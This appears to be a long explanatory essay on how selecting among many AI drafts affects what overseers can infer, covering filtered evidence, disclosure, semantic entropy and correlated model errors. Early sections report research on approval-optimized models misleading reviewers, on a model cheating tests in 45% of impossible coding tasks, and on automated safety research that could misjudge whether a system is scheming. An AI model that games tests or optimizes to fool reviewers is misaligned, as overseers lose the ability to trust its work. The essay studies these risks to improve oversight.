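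The criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary, competent training, and its effect sizes are probably inflated. But people still approved more wrong answers from the trained models. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because real reviewers often cannot check everything either. On that reading, the experiment supports a narrower finding, that optimizing for approval favors persuasiveness over truth when the scorer cannot see what makes an answer right. The hospital's scoring model is in a similar position if nobody has given it the two format specifications. The critics accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say that this has already happened in products tuned on user feedback.

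There is also evidence that pressure to persuade can be beneficial. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared debate strategies optimized to persuade with strategies optimized to be correct, using models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The strategies optimized for correctness often did better on the training questions, but the persuasive ones frequently matched or beat them on new questions. In a debate an opponent can attack a false argument, which probably makes falsehoods less persuasive, but the manager sees a plan that nobody argues against.

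### Where the remaining errors collect

If reviewers and selectors share blind spots, most of the errors that survive selection should fall in those blind spots. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, make this point as part of a larger argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine a proposal to have AI agents do the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. The research would end in an overall assessment of whether the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

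1. The assessment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.
2. Training on human feedback makes the agents' work look correct to human judges.
3. On these tasks, looking correct is poor evidence of being correct. The errors that remain are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
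4. Human researchers make errors too, but nobody has optimized their work for approval to the same extent, and reviewers are used to the kinds of mistake they make.
5. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose a bad result. Here the practical test is to deploy the system, and a failure could be catastrophic.
6. The assessment could therefore survive extensive human review and still be wrong.

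The third premise can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that a larger *share* of the remaining errors is hidden. In the example of the 100 plans, a quarter of the flaws are hidden at first, and all of them are once the selector has discarded the visible ones, but the number of hidden flaws is still ten. The share rises by arithmetic whenever the selector catches what reviewers catch, so we don't need evidence about deceptive models to show it.

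The stronger version is that optimization makes hidden errors more common in the work that reaches the reviewer. This requires persuasive but wrong work to win more often than sound work, as it does in the example (30% against 10%). Bowkis and colleagues say that errors could become harder to spot over time, but they do not measure how fast. The results of Wen and colleagues offer some support for the stronger version, subject to the problems already described. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy of only about two points when they added a selector. The weak version is close to certain under its assumptions, but the size of the stronger effect is unknown.

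The fourth premise also includes what Bowkis and colleagues call "alien mistakes". An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Such an error can occur without any selection for persuasiveness, and it is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Agents also produce a lot of work quickly, which can push reviewers to hurry.

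Examples of misconduct by current models do not show how many errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but that figure includes only the cheating that somebody caught.

The fifth premise hardly applies to the hospital. Someone will find any unreadable records the next morning, or sooner if there is a trial migration. The argument is much more worrying where approval is the last check before an irreversible action. Bowkis and colleagues see some value in better review, including interfaces that require agents to point out their important decisions, but they expect it to fall short because the reviewers would still have the same limits of judgement.

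### Counting persuasive falsehoods

In 2022, commenters on an online AI safety forum tried to estimate how many convincing proposals are wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues do not attempt. They were commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post in favor of building AI that helps with alignment research. One objected that searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

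Another source gives a numerical example. Of the 2^10,000 possible documents of 10,000 bits, suppose 2^200 are proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. If a system picks at random among the promising ones, it has a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one, or about 1 in 10^30. It would need another 100 bits of selection for correctness, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. Further selection for looking promising would not help, because all 2^200 already do.

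The figures are made up, but the reason behind them is general. To be good as well as look good, a proposal has to meet an additional complicated requirement, and each such requirement rules out nearly all long documents.

A critic in the thread objected that the argument applies equally to people writing proposals, yet human researchers do sometimes produce good work. Defenders answered that a researcher trying to find the truth does not choose at random from everything that would convince a reader, but from a small and unusually truthful part of it. They added that honest mistakes are less likely to be shaped to get past review.

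This is a good answer, but it implies that counting the possible proposals is not enough. How often the writer, human or machine, produces each kind is what matters. Like human writers, language models don't start from random strings, because they learn first from human writing. In the earlier example, the system wrote six sound plans for every one with a hidden flaw, regardless of how many convincing falsehoods are possible. One participant therefore suggested training AI to imitate human research instead of rewarding it for favorable reviews. The imitation result from Hackenburg and colleagues fits that suggestion, but it is only one result, and from a different field.

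The amount of selection also matters. Best-of-16 makes no draft more than sixteen times as likely, so it applies at most 4 bits of selection. Best-of-1,000 applies at most about 10. If one draft in a thousand has a hidden flaw, best-of-16 picks a flawed plan at most 1.6% of the time, even if flawed plans always win. If one in ten does, that maximum rises to 81%. Training can select much more strongly, so the counting argument is a more serious objection to training on approval than to best-of-16.

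The critic found it implausible that a reviewer's skill would make no difference until it was nearly perfect, and a defender of the counting argument agreed that this was their main remaining disagreement. The critic also pointed out that work is harder to check in some fields than in others. In mathematics, recognizing a good result is far easier than producing one, and alignment research seemed to lie somewhere in the middle. Another participant offered cryptography as a warning. AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken roughly a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand, and nobody has proved it secure.

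Several participants thought longer review would help. One guessed that the number of convincing proposals might shrink from 2^300 under the quick checks used in training to 2^200 for an expert with a month and 2^150 for an expert with five years. By those guesses, almost all convincing proposals would still be wrong. The critic was more hopeful, agreeing that fooling the reviewer is easier in short evaluations but thinking that good work soon becomes easier than faking it in long ones where informed people point out holes.

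## What a reader can infer from a selected proposal

Suppose the plan on the manager's screen includes an argument that copying everything overnight is safe, with a note that the argument passed an automatic check. How much the note should reassure her depends on whether the system wrote one argument and checked it, or wrote sixteen and displayed one that passed. She would read the same words either way. *Filtered evidence* is evidence that someone or something has selected before the reader sees it, and the reader can't judge its weight from its content alone.

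### One argument out of sixteen

Suppose an argument passes the check 90% of the time if overnight copying is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. The manager starts with even odds. If the system wrote a single argument and it passed, she can use Bayes' rule to multiply her odds by 90/30, which gives 3 to 1 that copying is safe, a probability of 75%.

If the system wrote sixteen arguments and shows the overseer one that passed, she learns only that at least one passed. That is practically certain if copying is safe. If copying is unsafe, each argument still has a 30% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the sixteen passes is 1 − 0.7^16, or about 99.7%. Seeing a passing argument therefore barely changes her odds that copying is safe.

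| Arguments written | Chance that at least one passes if copying is unsafe | Odds that copying is safe, after seeing one that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 51% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 94% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 1.003 to 1 |

She could infer far more from the results of the other fifteen. Each pass multiplies the odds that copying is safe by 3, and each failure divides them by 7, because arguments fail 10% of the time if copying is safe and 70% if it isn't. If 14 of the 16 passed, the odds are about 98,000 to 1 that copying is safe. If only 5 passed, they are about 8 million to 1 that it isn't. With 10 passes the odds are 2 to 1 against safety, and with 11 they are about 10 to 1 in favor. These figures assume independent attempts, but drafts by one model tend to share mistakes, so the real evidence would be weaker.

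The number of candidates is crucial here, although it dropped out of the earlier calculation of a plan's quality from its score. Each draft in that calculation had its own quality, and the winner's score was direct evidence of it. Now the manager wants to know whether a single claim is true, which doesn't depend on which of the sixteen arguments is shown, and the system has had sixteen chances to find support for that claim.

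She also needs to know the selection rule. If the system picked one of the sixteen arguments at random, checked it and reported the result whatever it was, a pass again gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor. If it wrote arguments one at a time and stopped at the first pass, the number of attempts is also evidence. A pass on the first attempt gives 3 to 1 in favor, a pass on the second gives 7 to 3 against, and a pass on the third gives about 16 to 1 against. Learning that the system made sixteen attempts therefore tells her almost nothing if it always makes sixteen, but is very strong evidence against the argument if it stopped at its first success. A manager who thinks the system is equally likely to have made one attempt or a fixed sixteen should put the odds at about 1.5 to 1 in favor.

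Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, made the same point in his 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails. A companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, describes a "clever arguer" who is paid to argue for a conclusion and writes it down before looking for reasons. The reasons the arguer adds afterward cannot make the conclusion any more likely to be true.

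The content of the argument still has value. If it includes the claim that both systems store dates in the same format, and the manager confirms this, the fact holds no matter how many drafts the AI wrote. But she would be wrong to treat the argument as a fair sample of what there was to say. An argument chosen because it passed may leave out the mismatched record formats, so the absence of any mention of a mismatch is very weak evidence that the formats match.

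### Disclosure by interested parties

Economists have studied a similar problem, usually with a seller who knows more than the buyer. Suppose a software vendor has one verified test result between 0 and 10, which it can show or withhold but not alter. A vendor with a 10 will show it. A buyer who sees nothing then concludes that the result is below 10, so a vendor with a 9 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies at every step down, until only a vendor with a 0 has nothing to gain by showing its result. This *unraveling* result goes back to papers by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman in 1981. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a buyer who assumes the worst about anything the seller withholds can reach the decision she would have made with all the facts. Less sophisticated buyers can sometimes reach it too if informed parties with opposing interests compete to persuade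 them, an idea that AI debate also relies on.

Unraveling requires a buyer who knows that the vendor has a result and treats silence as bad news. In practice, unraveling often fails. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies in which restaurants withheld hygiene grades and food makers withheld nutritional information. The hospital's manager is in a worse position than those customers because she doesn't know that the other fifteen drafts exist, so their absence can't make her suspicious.

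It also fails when there is more evidence than room to show it. Farina and colleagues build on another model of Milgrom's, in which a sender has N pieces of evidence and can show at most K. In equilibrium, the sender shows the K most favorable. As N grows with K fixed, what the reader can learn eventually falls to zero, as it does in the sixteen-argument example. Requiring senders to show K pieces would then change little, because a sender with fifty results can easily find three good ones. Best-of-n works like this sender with K equal to one, even if nobody intends to mislead the manager.

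### When the best result is more informative than a random one

Selection can also help the reader. In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove that the highest results from a larger batch are more informative than the same number of randomly chosen results if the errors follow a normal distribution and the reader knows about the selection. With some other distributions, the selected results are less informative.

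Suppose the vendor tests one overnight plan in sixteen trial runs and reports only the best score. The plan's true quality is either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and each run's score is that quality plus a random error. The manager approves the plan if the reported score is above a pass mark, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If she chooses the best pass mark for each situation, she makes the wrong decision this often:

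| Distribution of errors | Shown one random run | Shown the best of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% | 3% |
| Gumbel | 18% | 18% |
| Exponential | 7% | 18% |

Normally distributed errors become rare very quickly as they get larger, so the highest of sixteen is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with 1 for a single error. The manager can subtract the expected inflation from the score and get a more precise measurement than an ordinary run would give her. In this example, that is equivalent to raising her pass mark from 1 to about 2.8.

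Large errors are relatively common in an exponential distribution, so the highest of sixteen is harder to predict than a single one, with a standard deviation of about 1.26. Exponential errors also never fall below zero, so a single random run that scores below 2 proves that the plan is bad. Reporting only the best run hides most such scores. Gumbel errors mark the boundary between distributions where selection helps the manager and those where it hurts her. Taking the highest of sixteen shifts the Gumbel distribution up by about 2.8 without changing its shape, so a manager who subtracts 2.8 learns as much from the best run as she would from a single random run.

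The result was different for the sixteen arguments because each could only pass or fail the check. When the manager knows that a score is the best of sixteen, she can require a higher one, but she can't require more than a pass. A much stricter check would make selection useful there too. Suppose arguments pass 5% of the time if copying is safe and 0.5% if it isn't. A single argument nearly always fails, which tells her little. With sixteen, at least one passes 56% of the time if copying is safe and 8% if it isn't. A pass is then somewhat weaker evidence of safety than a pass from a single argument (about 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1), but it happens often enough when copying is safe to be useful.

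This result is a serious objection to the view that selection always destroys information. It is a weaker defense of showing only the winner, because it compares one selected run with one random run, and the manager might prefer to see all sixteen. With normal errors, the average of all sixteen scores would lead her to the wrong decision only about three times in 100,000. The result also depends on her knowing how extreme errors are distributed, and developers have tested that part of a scoring model's behavior least.

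Above all, she has to know about the selection. If she doesn't, and leaves her pass mark at 1, she approves 94% of the bad plans and is wrong 47% of the time overall when the errors are normal. Some unannounced selection is harmless. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), an earlier working paper by the same three economists, shows that with symmetric errors and evenly balanced stakes, an unsuspecting reader does exactly as well with the better of two results as with a random one. If she was strongly inclined to refuse, she can even gain, because selection makes her approve more good plans without letting through many more bad ones. In this example, choosing the best of sixteen is far more selection than is harmless. Not knowing the batch size also tends to hurt her, even if she suspects selection.

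The size of the batch can depend on the truth. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, study a sender who pays for each result, may know the truth, and shows the reader only the best result. A sender with a bad case has a reason to keep trying until a result makes the case look good. Selection can make the best result more or less informative, depending on how many more attempts the sender makes when the case is bad. A coding tool that allows extra attempts when early ones fail could create the same pattern without any intent to deceive.

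### Whether people make the correction

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this at the University of Bonn with a task that required very little statistics. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting. After a guess of "above", any missing number had to be 50, 70 or 90, so 70 was the sensible figure to assume.

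In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Those numbers average 130, but the best estimate is 110, which counts the two missing numbers as 70 each. A control group that saw the two 70s gave a median answer of 110, while the main group's median was 120. Over all eight rounds, the main group's average answer was about halfway between the correct estimate and the plain average of the visible numbers.

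Few individuals consistently made about half the correction, though. Among participants who followed a stable rule, 87% either made the full correction or ignored the missing numbers entirely. Almost 80% could say what numbers above or below 100 would average when Enke asked them directly, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Six earlier practice rounds with feedback did not help, but a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average neglect from 50% of the full error to 30%. Enke concludes that many people had not thought of the missing numbers.

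*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment on learning from other people's successes, with 192 participants in Berlin. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totaled at least 22. Participants saw one die and decided whether to invest €1 for a possible €3.40. They knew how the dice worked, so they could have calculated that investing was justified only if their die showed a 9 or a 10, which happens 20% of the time. They could also look at the results of projects in which others had invested after seeing a different die. Those projects succeeded unusually often because the investors had mostly picked ones where that die showed a high number.

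| What participants saw of others' projects | Share of opportunities taken, last five rounds |
|---|---|
| All projects | 28% |
| Only projects that others had invested in | 36% |
| The same, but one of the others was a computer that picked only successes | 42% |
| Only projects that others had invested in after seeing the same die | 29% |

The computer was a perfect selector, and adding it made people's decisions worse. A better selector produces a more impressive visible record, which is more misleading to a reader who takes it as typical. A manager could make the same mistake by judging overnight migrations by the ones that hospitals chose to go ahead with. In the last row, the selection did no harm, because participants could compare each project with past projects that had looked the same to the people choosing them.

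Barron and colleagues then ran a one-round version online. They compared each person's choices with those the same person made when told the correct odds and when told the odds the selected record seemed to imply. In the main version, with 202 people, about 80% were at least partly naive about the selection, and 3% chose exactly as they did when told the correct odds. Some of that error had other causes, since people who saw no past record also invested too much. But the result was nearly the same when the researchers changed the target from 22 to 17, which brought people who saw no record closer to the correct choices.

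They also tried two remedies. One group answered leading questions meant to expose the mistake, and another received a table of how many projects earlier participants had invested in, which made it clear that some projects were missing. Neither group became less naive. Using two dice instead of three helped, but people remained much closer to the naive benchmark than to the correct one.

Degan, Li and Xie (2019) ran a similar test in *Persuasion Bias in Science*. A researcher wants an evaluator to approve a treatment that has a 50% chance of working at each of two sites, but can report a trial from only one. In one condition, the researcher secretly learns the result at one site before choosing. If it is good, the researcher runs the trial there, and if it is bad, at the other site. A good trial result then appears 75% of the time instead of 50%, so it is weaker evidence. After seeing one,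 the evaluator should expect the treatment to work at two thirds of the sites on average, rather than the three quarters implied by a good result from a site chosen without this knowledge. A bad result means that the treatment failed at both sites.

The researchers mostly played as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, selection should sometimes hurt the researcher, because a wary evaluator rejects a good result she would otherwise have accepted. In the experiment, the researchers always gained from selection, which suggests the evaluators did not discount good results enough. Selection still helped the evaluators when the cost of approval was low or moderate, and hurt them when it was fairly high. That fits the theory, since the researcher's choice of site reveals some private information.

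Farina and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when the reader knows n. Senders could show one or three signals from a pool as small as the number shown or as large as 10 or 50, and receivers always knew the pool's size. They became more skeptical as it grew but remained too optimistic in every condition. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a similar shortfall in skepticism in an experiment where senders could disclose up to two attributes. Senders expected receivers to become more skeptical about an undisclosed attribute, but receivers did not.

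All of these tasks were artificial, and a manager responsible for patients' records may think harder than someone playing for a few euros. But expertise may not be enough to correct for selection. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer in which both professionals and novices failed to account for the fact that mutual fund companies advertise only their best funds.

### What disclosing n and the rule can do

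The easiest remedy would be to add a line to the manager's screen saying that the system wrote sixteen arguments and is showing one that passed. It takes a few seconds to read and, if she reasons correctly, lowers her confidence from 75% back to 50%, because the argument gave her no good reason to be more confident. The line is more useful when the score is graded and its errors are well understood, because she can then use it to set the right pass mark. It is unnecessary with a sound proof checker.

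Disclosing the batch size may also change what vendors do. In Lauermann and Wolinsky's model, a sender spends a significant amount on extra attempts when its batch size is hidden, even if each attempt is cheap, but would spend little if the batch size were visible. A vendor that had to publish its batch size would have less reason to make extra attempts just to get an impressive result.

The experiments suggest that many readers would not make the correction. Enke's participants knew the selection rule and Farina and colleagues' receivers knew n, so the errors in those studies occurred despite disclosure. "Best of 16" without explanation might even increase the manager's confidence because it sounds thorough, though none of these experiments tested that wording.

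The system could instead do the calculation for her and put the result in the line, for example that a search of this size finds a passing argument 99.7% of the time even when copying is unsafe. Enke's hint gives some reason to think that pointing directly at what is missing would work better than describing the procedure. But somebody would first have to measure how often the check passes bad arguments, and probably nobody has done that for hospital migrations.

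Even a perfectly worded line only gives the overseer reason to put almost no weight on the passing argument, which leaves her at even odds on whether overnight copying is safe. The system already has better evidence on that question, because it checked all sixteen arguments and has a count of how many failed.

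## What the spread of candidates shows

The number of arguments that failed the check is one measure of how far the candidates disagree. For the sixteen migration plans, the system could also show the manager how widely their scores vary, how many different strategies they propose, or the model's reported confidence. These three measures often indicate different levels of disagreement.

*Spread in scores* is the variation in proxy scores, while *spread in substance* is the variation in what the candidates propose. The eleven overnight plans might score anywhere from 50 to 78 because some are better written, although they all recommend the same strategy. An overnight plan and a department-by-department plan might both score 78. The scores help correct an inflated winning score, but the manager would not learn from them that there is another way to do the job. *Stated confidence* is a figure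 the model writes when asked how sure it is. This figure is also model output, so a model could put 90% on all sixteen plans, including plans that contradict each other.

### Counting meanings

A common measure of spread in substance is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed as a way to catch false answers. In its simplest form, it takes four steps:

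1. The system draws several answers to the same question.
2. A language model compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together.
3. Each group's share, p, is its number of answers divided by the total.
4. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, uses the same formula. Grouping the hospital's drafts by strategy gives shares of 11/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The three terms are about 0.26, 0.35 and 0.17, which add up to an entropy of 0.78. Raising e to that power gives 2.2, the *effective number* of groups, meaning the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy.

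| How sixteen drafts divide | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0 | 1 |
| 15 and 1 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 11, 4 and 1 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| All different | 2.77 | 16 |

By this measure, the hospital's plans look much like an even split between two strategies, but they are not. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, read the effective number together with the share of the largest group. For a manager, "11, 4 and 1" is simpler and more informative than 0.78.

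The result also depends on what counts as the same meaning. If the eleven overnight plans split six to five on whether the wards keep paper copies, counting that as a difference in meaning raises the effective number to 3.5, with no change to the plans. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the software separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year.

Long texts are harder to group because two plans can agree on most points and differ on one. Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared several fresh answers to each question. The hospital could do the same with its winning plan. If one claim in the plan is that both systems store dates in the same format, the hospital could ask the model several more times whether they do. This might expose a disagreement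 that a count of strategies would miss.

Whether a small group of drafts appears in a batch also depends partly on luck. If the model raises the problem of mismatched formats in one draft out of sixteen on average, another batch of sixteen would contain no such draft about 36% of the time.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems, with ten answers to each question. The average AUROC was 0.790, which means a random wrong answer would have higher entropy than a random right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy based on wording instead of meaning reached 0.691, and a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true reached 0.698.

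These figures count every kind of error, but the measure targets only *confabulations*, wrong answers that change from one random sample to the next. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one. If all sixteen answers are identical, the entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, perhaps because it learned a common misconception.

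Later papers raise other objections to semantic entropy. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that entropy-based estimates fail in some scenarios and proposes a successor. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that the measure is unreliable because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities it gives to particular texts. Counting answers avoids using those probabilities directly, though changing the model would still change which answers come up. Semantic entropy is still a standard point of comparison, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark of detection methods, includes it.

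A more recent model gave less encouraging results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and state its confidence each time. They adjusted both stated confidence and agreement among the answers to fit known answers, then tested them on other questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Stated confidence scored 0.174 and agreement 0.191, though the figure for agreement covers only multiple-choice questions. Predicting the model's average accuracy every time would score about 0.21 on either set, so both measures improved on it only modestly. On questions about detecting deception, none of the confidence measures did better than chance.

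Disagreement also means something different for a plan than for a fact. If sixteen answers to a question with one right answer split 11, 4 and 1, at least five are wrong. But two plans, such as copying overnight and copying by department, could both work or both fail. The manager can see from a split between plans that the system made a choice on her behalf, which is useful to know even if the choice was good.

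### Sixteen drafts, about two opinions

If sixteen consultants worked separately and eleven recommended an overnight migration, the manager would have good reason to take the idea seriously. The same agreement among sixteen drafts from one model deserves less weight, because the drafts share the same training and instructions. If the instructions gave the wrong number of records, every draft would repeat the mistake.

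The effective sample size expresses this as a number. Suppose n estimates each have an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of v ÷ m. Setting these equal gives

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Sixteen candidates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones (m = 16 ÷ 8.5). With a correlation of 0.1, m is 6.4, and with 0.9 it is 1.1. Drawing more candidates barely helps once the correlation is substantial. At 0.5, even a million candidates are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

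If the sixteen safety arguments were independent, 14 passes would put the odds that copying overnight is safe at about 98,000 to 1. If they provide only as much evidence as 1.9 independent arguments with the same pass rate, the odds fall to about 4 to 1. This adjustment is crude, because the correct odds depend on exactly how the arguments' errors are correlated, and nobody has measured r for arguments about hospital migrations. But a display that multiplied the sixteen results together as if they were independent could greatly overstate the odds of safety.

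Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for AI-generated safety research. They argue that even if each piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, the overall assessment could be catastrophically wrong if it misjudges how correlated those uncertainties are. Human researchers share biases too, but copies of one AI agent also share weights and training data, and they can produce so much evidence that the connections within it are hard to trace.

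### Asking several models

Collecting plans from several companies' models is only a partial remedy, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

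Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, given two models' accuracy. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even though the researchers compared each model only with other developers' models. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

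Sometimes every model in a group gets a question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 difficult questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Its actual share varied roughly evenly from 23% to 100%, so on a typical question about 60% of the models gave the same wrong answer.

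*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of questions. Voting can still be useful, because a developer without an answer key may not know which model is best.

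The r in the formula describes the correlation between numerical errors, which none of these percentages measures. The percentages also don't prove that shared training is the cause, because a multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong option that people would probably choose too. Whatever the cause, the manager would be wrong to count each model as an independent vote.

The same overlap affects selectors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In Goel and colleagues' example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A hospital that buys its planning and scoring models from different companies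 may still get two systems that miss the same flaw.

Migration plans are open-ended, so multiple-choice tests are only an indirect guide. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with software that turns texts into numbers and compares them. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly chose a river.

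Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such scores overstate how similar the answers are. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so the software rates them as similar even if their ideas differ. In the researchers' tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but nobody can tell how unusual it is without human answers for comparison.

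They then counted ideas directly, using a language model to label 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, while many other images, such as sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, appeared less often. Of the 617 responses with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The effective number of ideas among them was 1.86, a little lower than for the hospital's plans. Changing the prompt increased the variety, so a popular idea can crowd out others that the model can produce.

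85% agreement on a question with no right answer is clearly a habit, even though there is nothing wrong with comparing time to a river. The eleven overnight plans may also partly reflect a habit.

### What people do when they see disagreement

Even a good measure of spread helps only if the overseer uses it well. In one experiment, 252 adults in the United States and Britain said which European country they thought has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages on the question. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. Asking for an answer first let the researchers count how many participants switched to the answer that most of the passages gave.

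| What participants read | Switched to a correct majority answer | Switched to a wrong majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages that disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Seeing disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. It therefore didn't appear to help them judge when to trust the AI, although the groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

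Disagreement seemed to make some people read more carefully. After adjusting for factors such as how many of the passages were correct, participants who saw conflicting passages scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher on questions about the content and rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower. Comprehension improved with two passages but not clearly with three, possibly because two conflicting passages have no majority, so readers have to weigh the content, whereas some people with three followed the majority. A majority is weak evidence if all three passages come from the same model.

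Contradictions within a single answer can also make people doubt it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions along with answers from a fictional AI, half of them wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent.

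That is a useful reduction, but most people still agreed with an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Participants agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradictions may mostly have cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have differed in other ways. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject good answers.

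A preliminary experiment on citations had a more selective result. When an AI expressed uncertainty in words, participants checked its citations more often. They became less likely to adopt answers whose citations did not match, but adopted answers with matching citations about as often. Those participants could check the citations, whereas the rules of the Nobel experiment forbade people to look anything up, so someone who noticed the conflict could do little more than trust the AI less.

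The manager's situation is more like that of the people with citations. Seeing only that the plans differ might make her warier of a good plan, but if the screen showed that they differ on whether the record formats match, she could ask a technician to check.

### How weather forecasters show spread

Weather forecasters have the longest experience of showing spread to people who must act on it. In an ensemble forecast, they run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs end in, say, frost to estimate its probability. The runs are often too alike, so forecasters correct the probabilities by comparing past ensembles with the weather that followed.

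In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, and others also saw an estimate of its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty estimate made better decisions about when to salt and when not to, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but combining it with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results.

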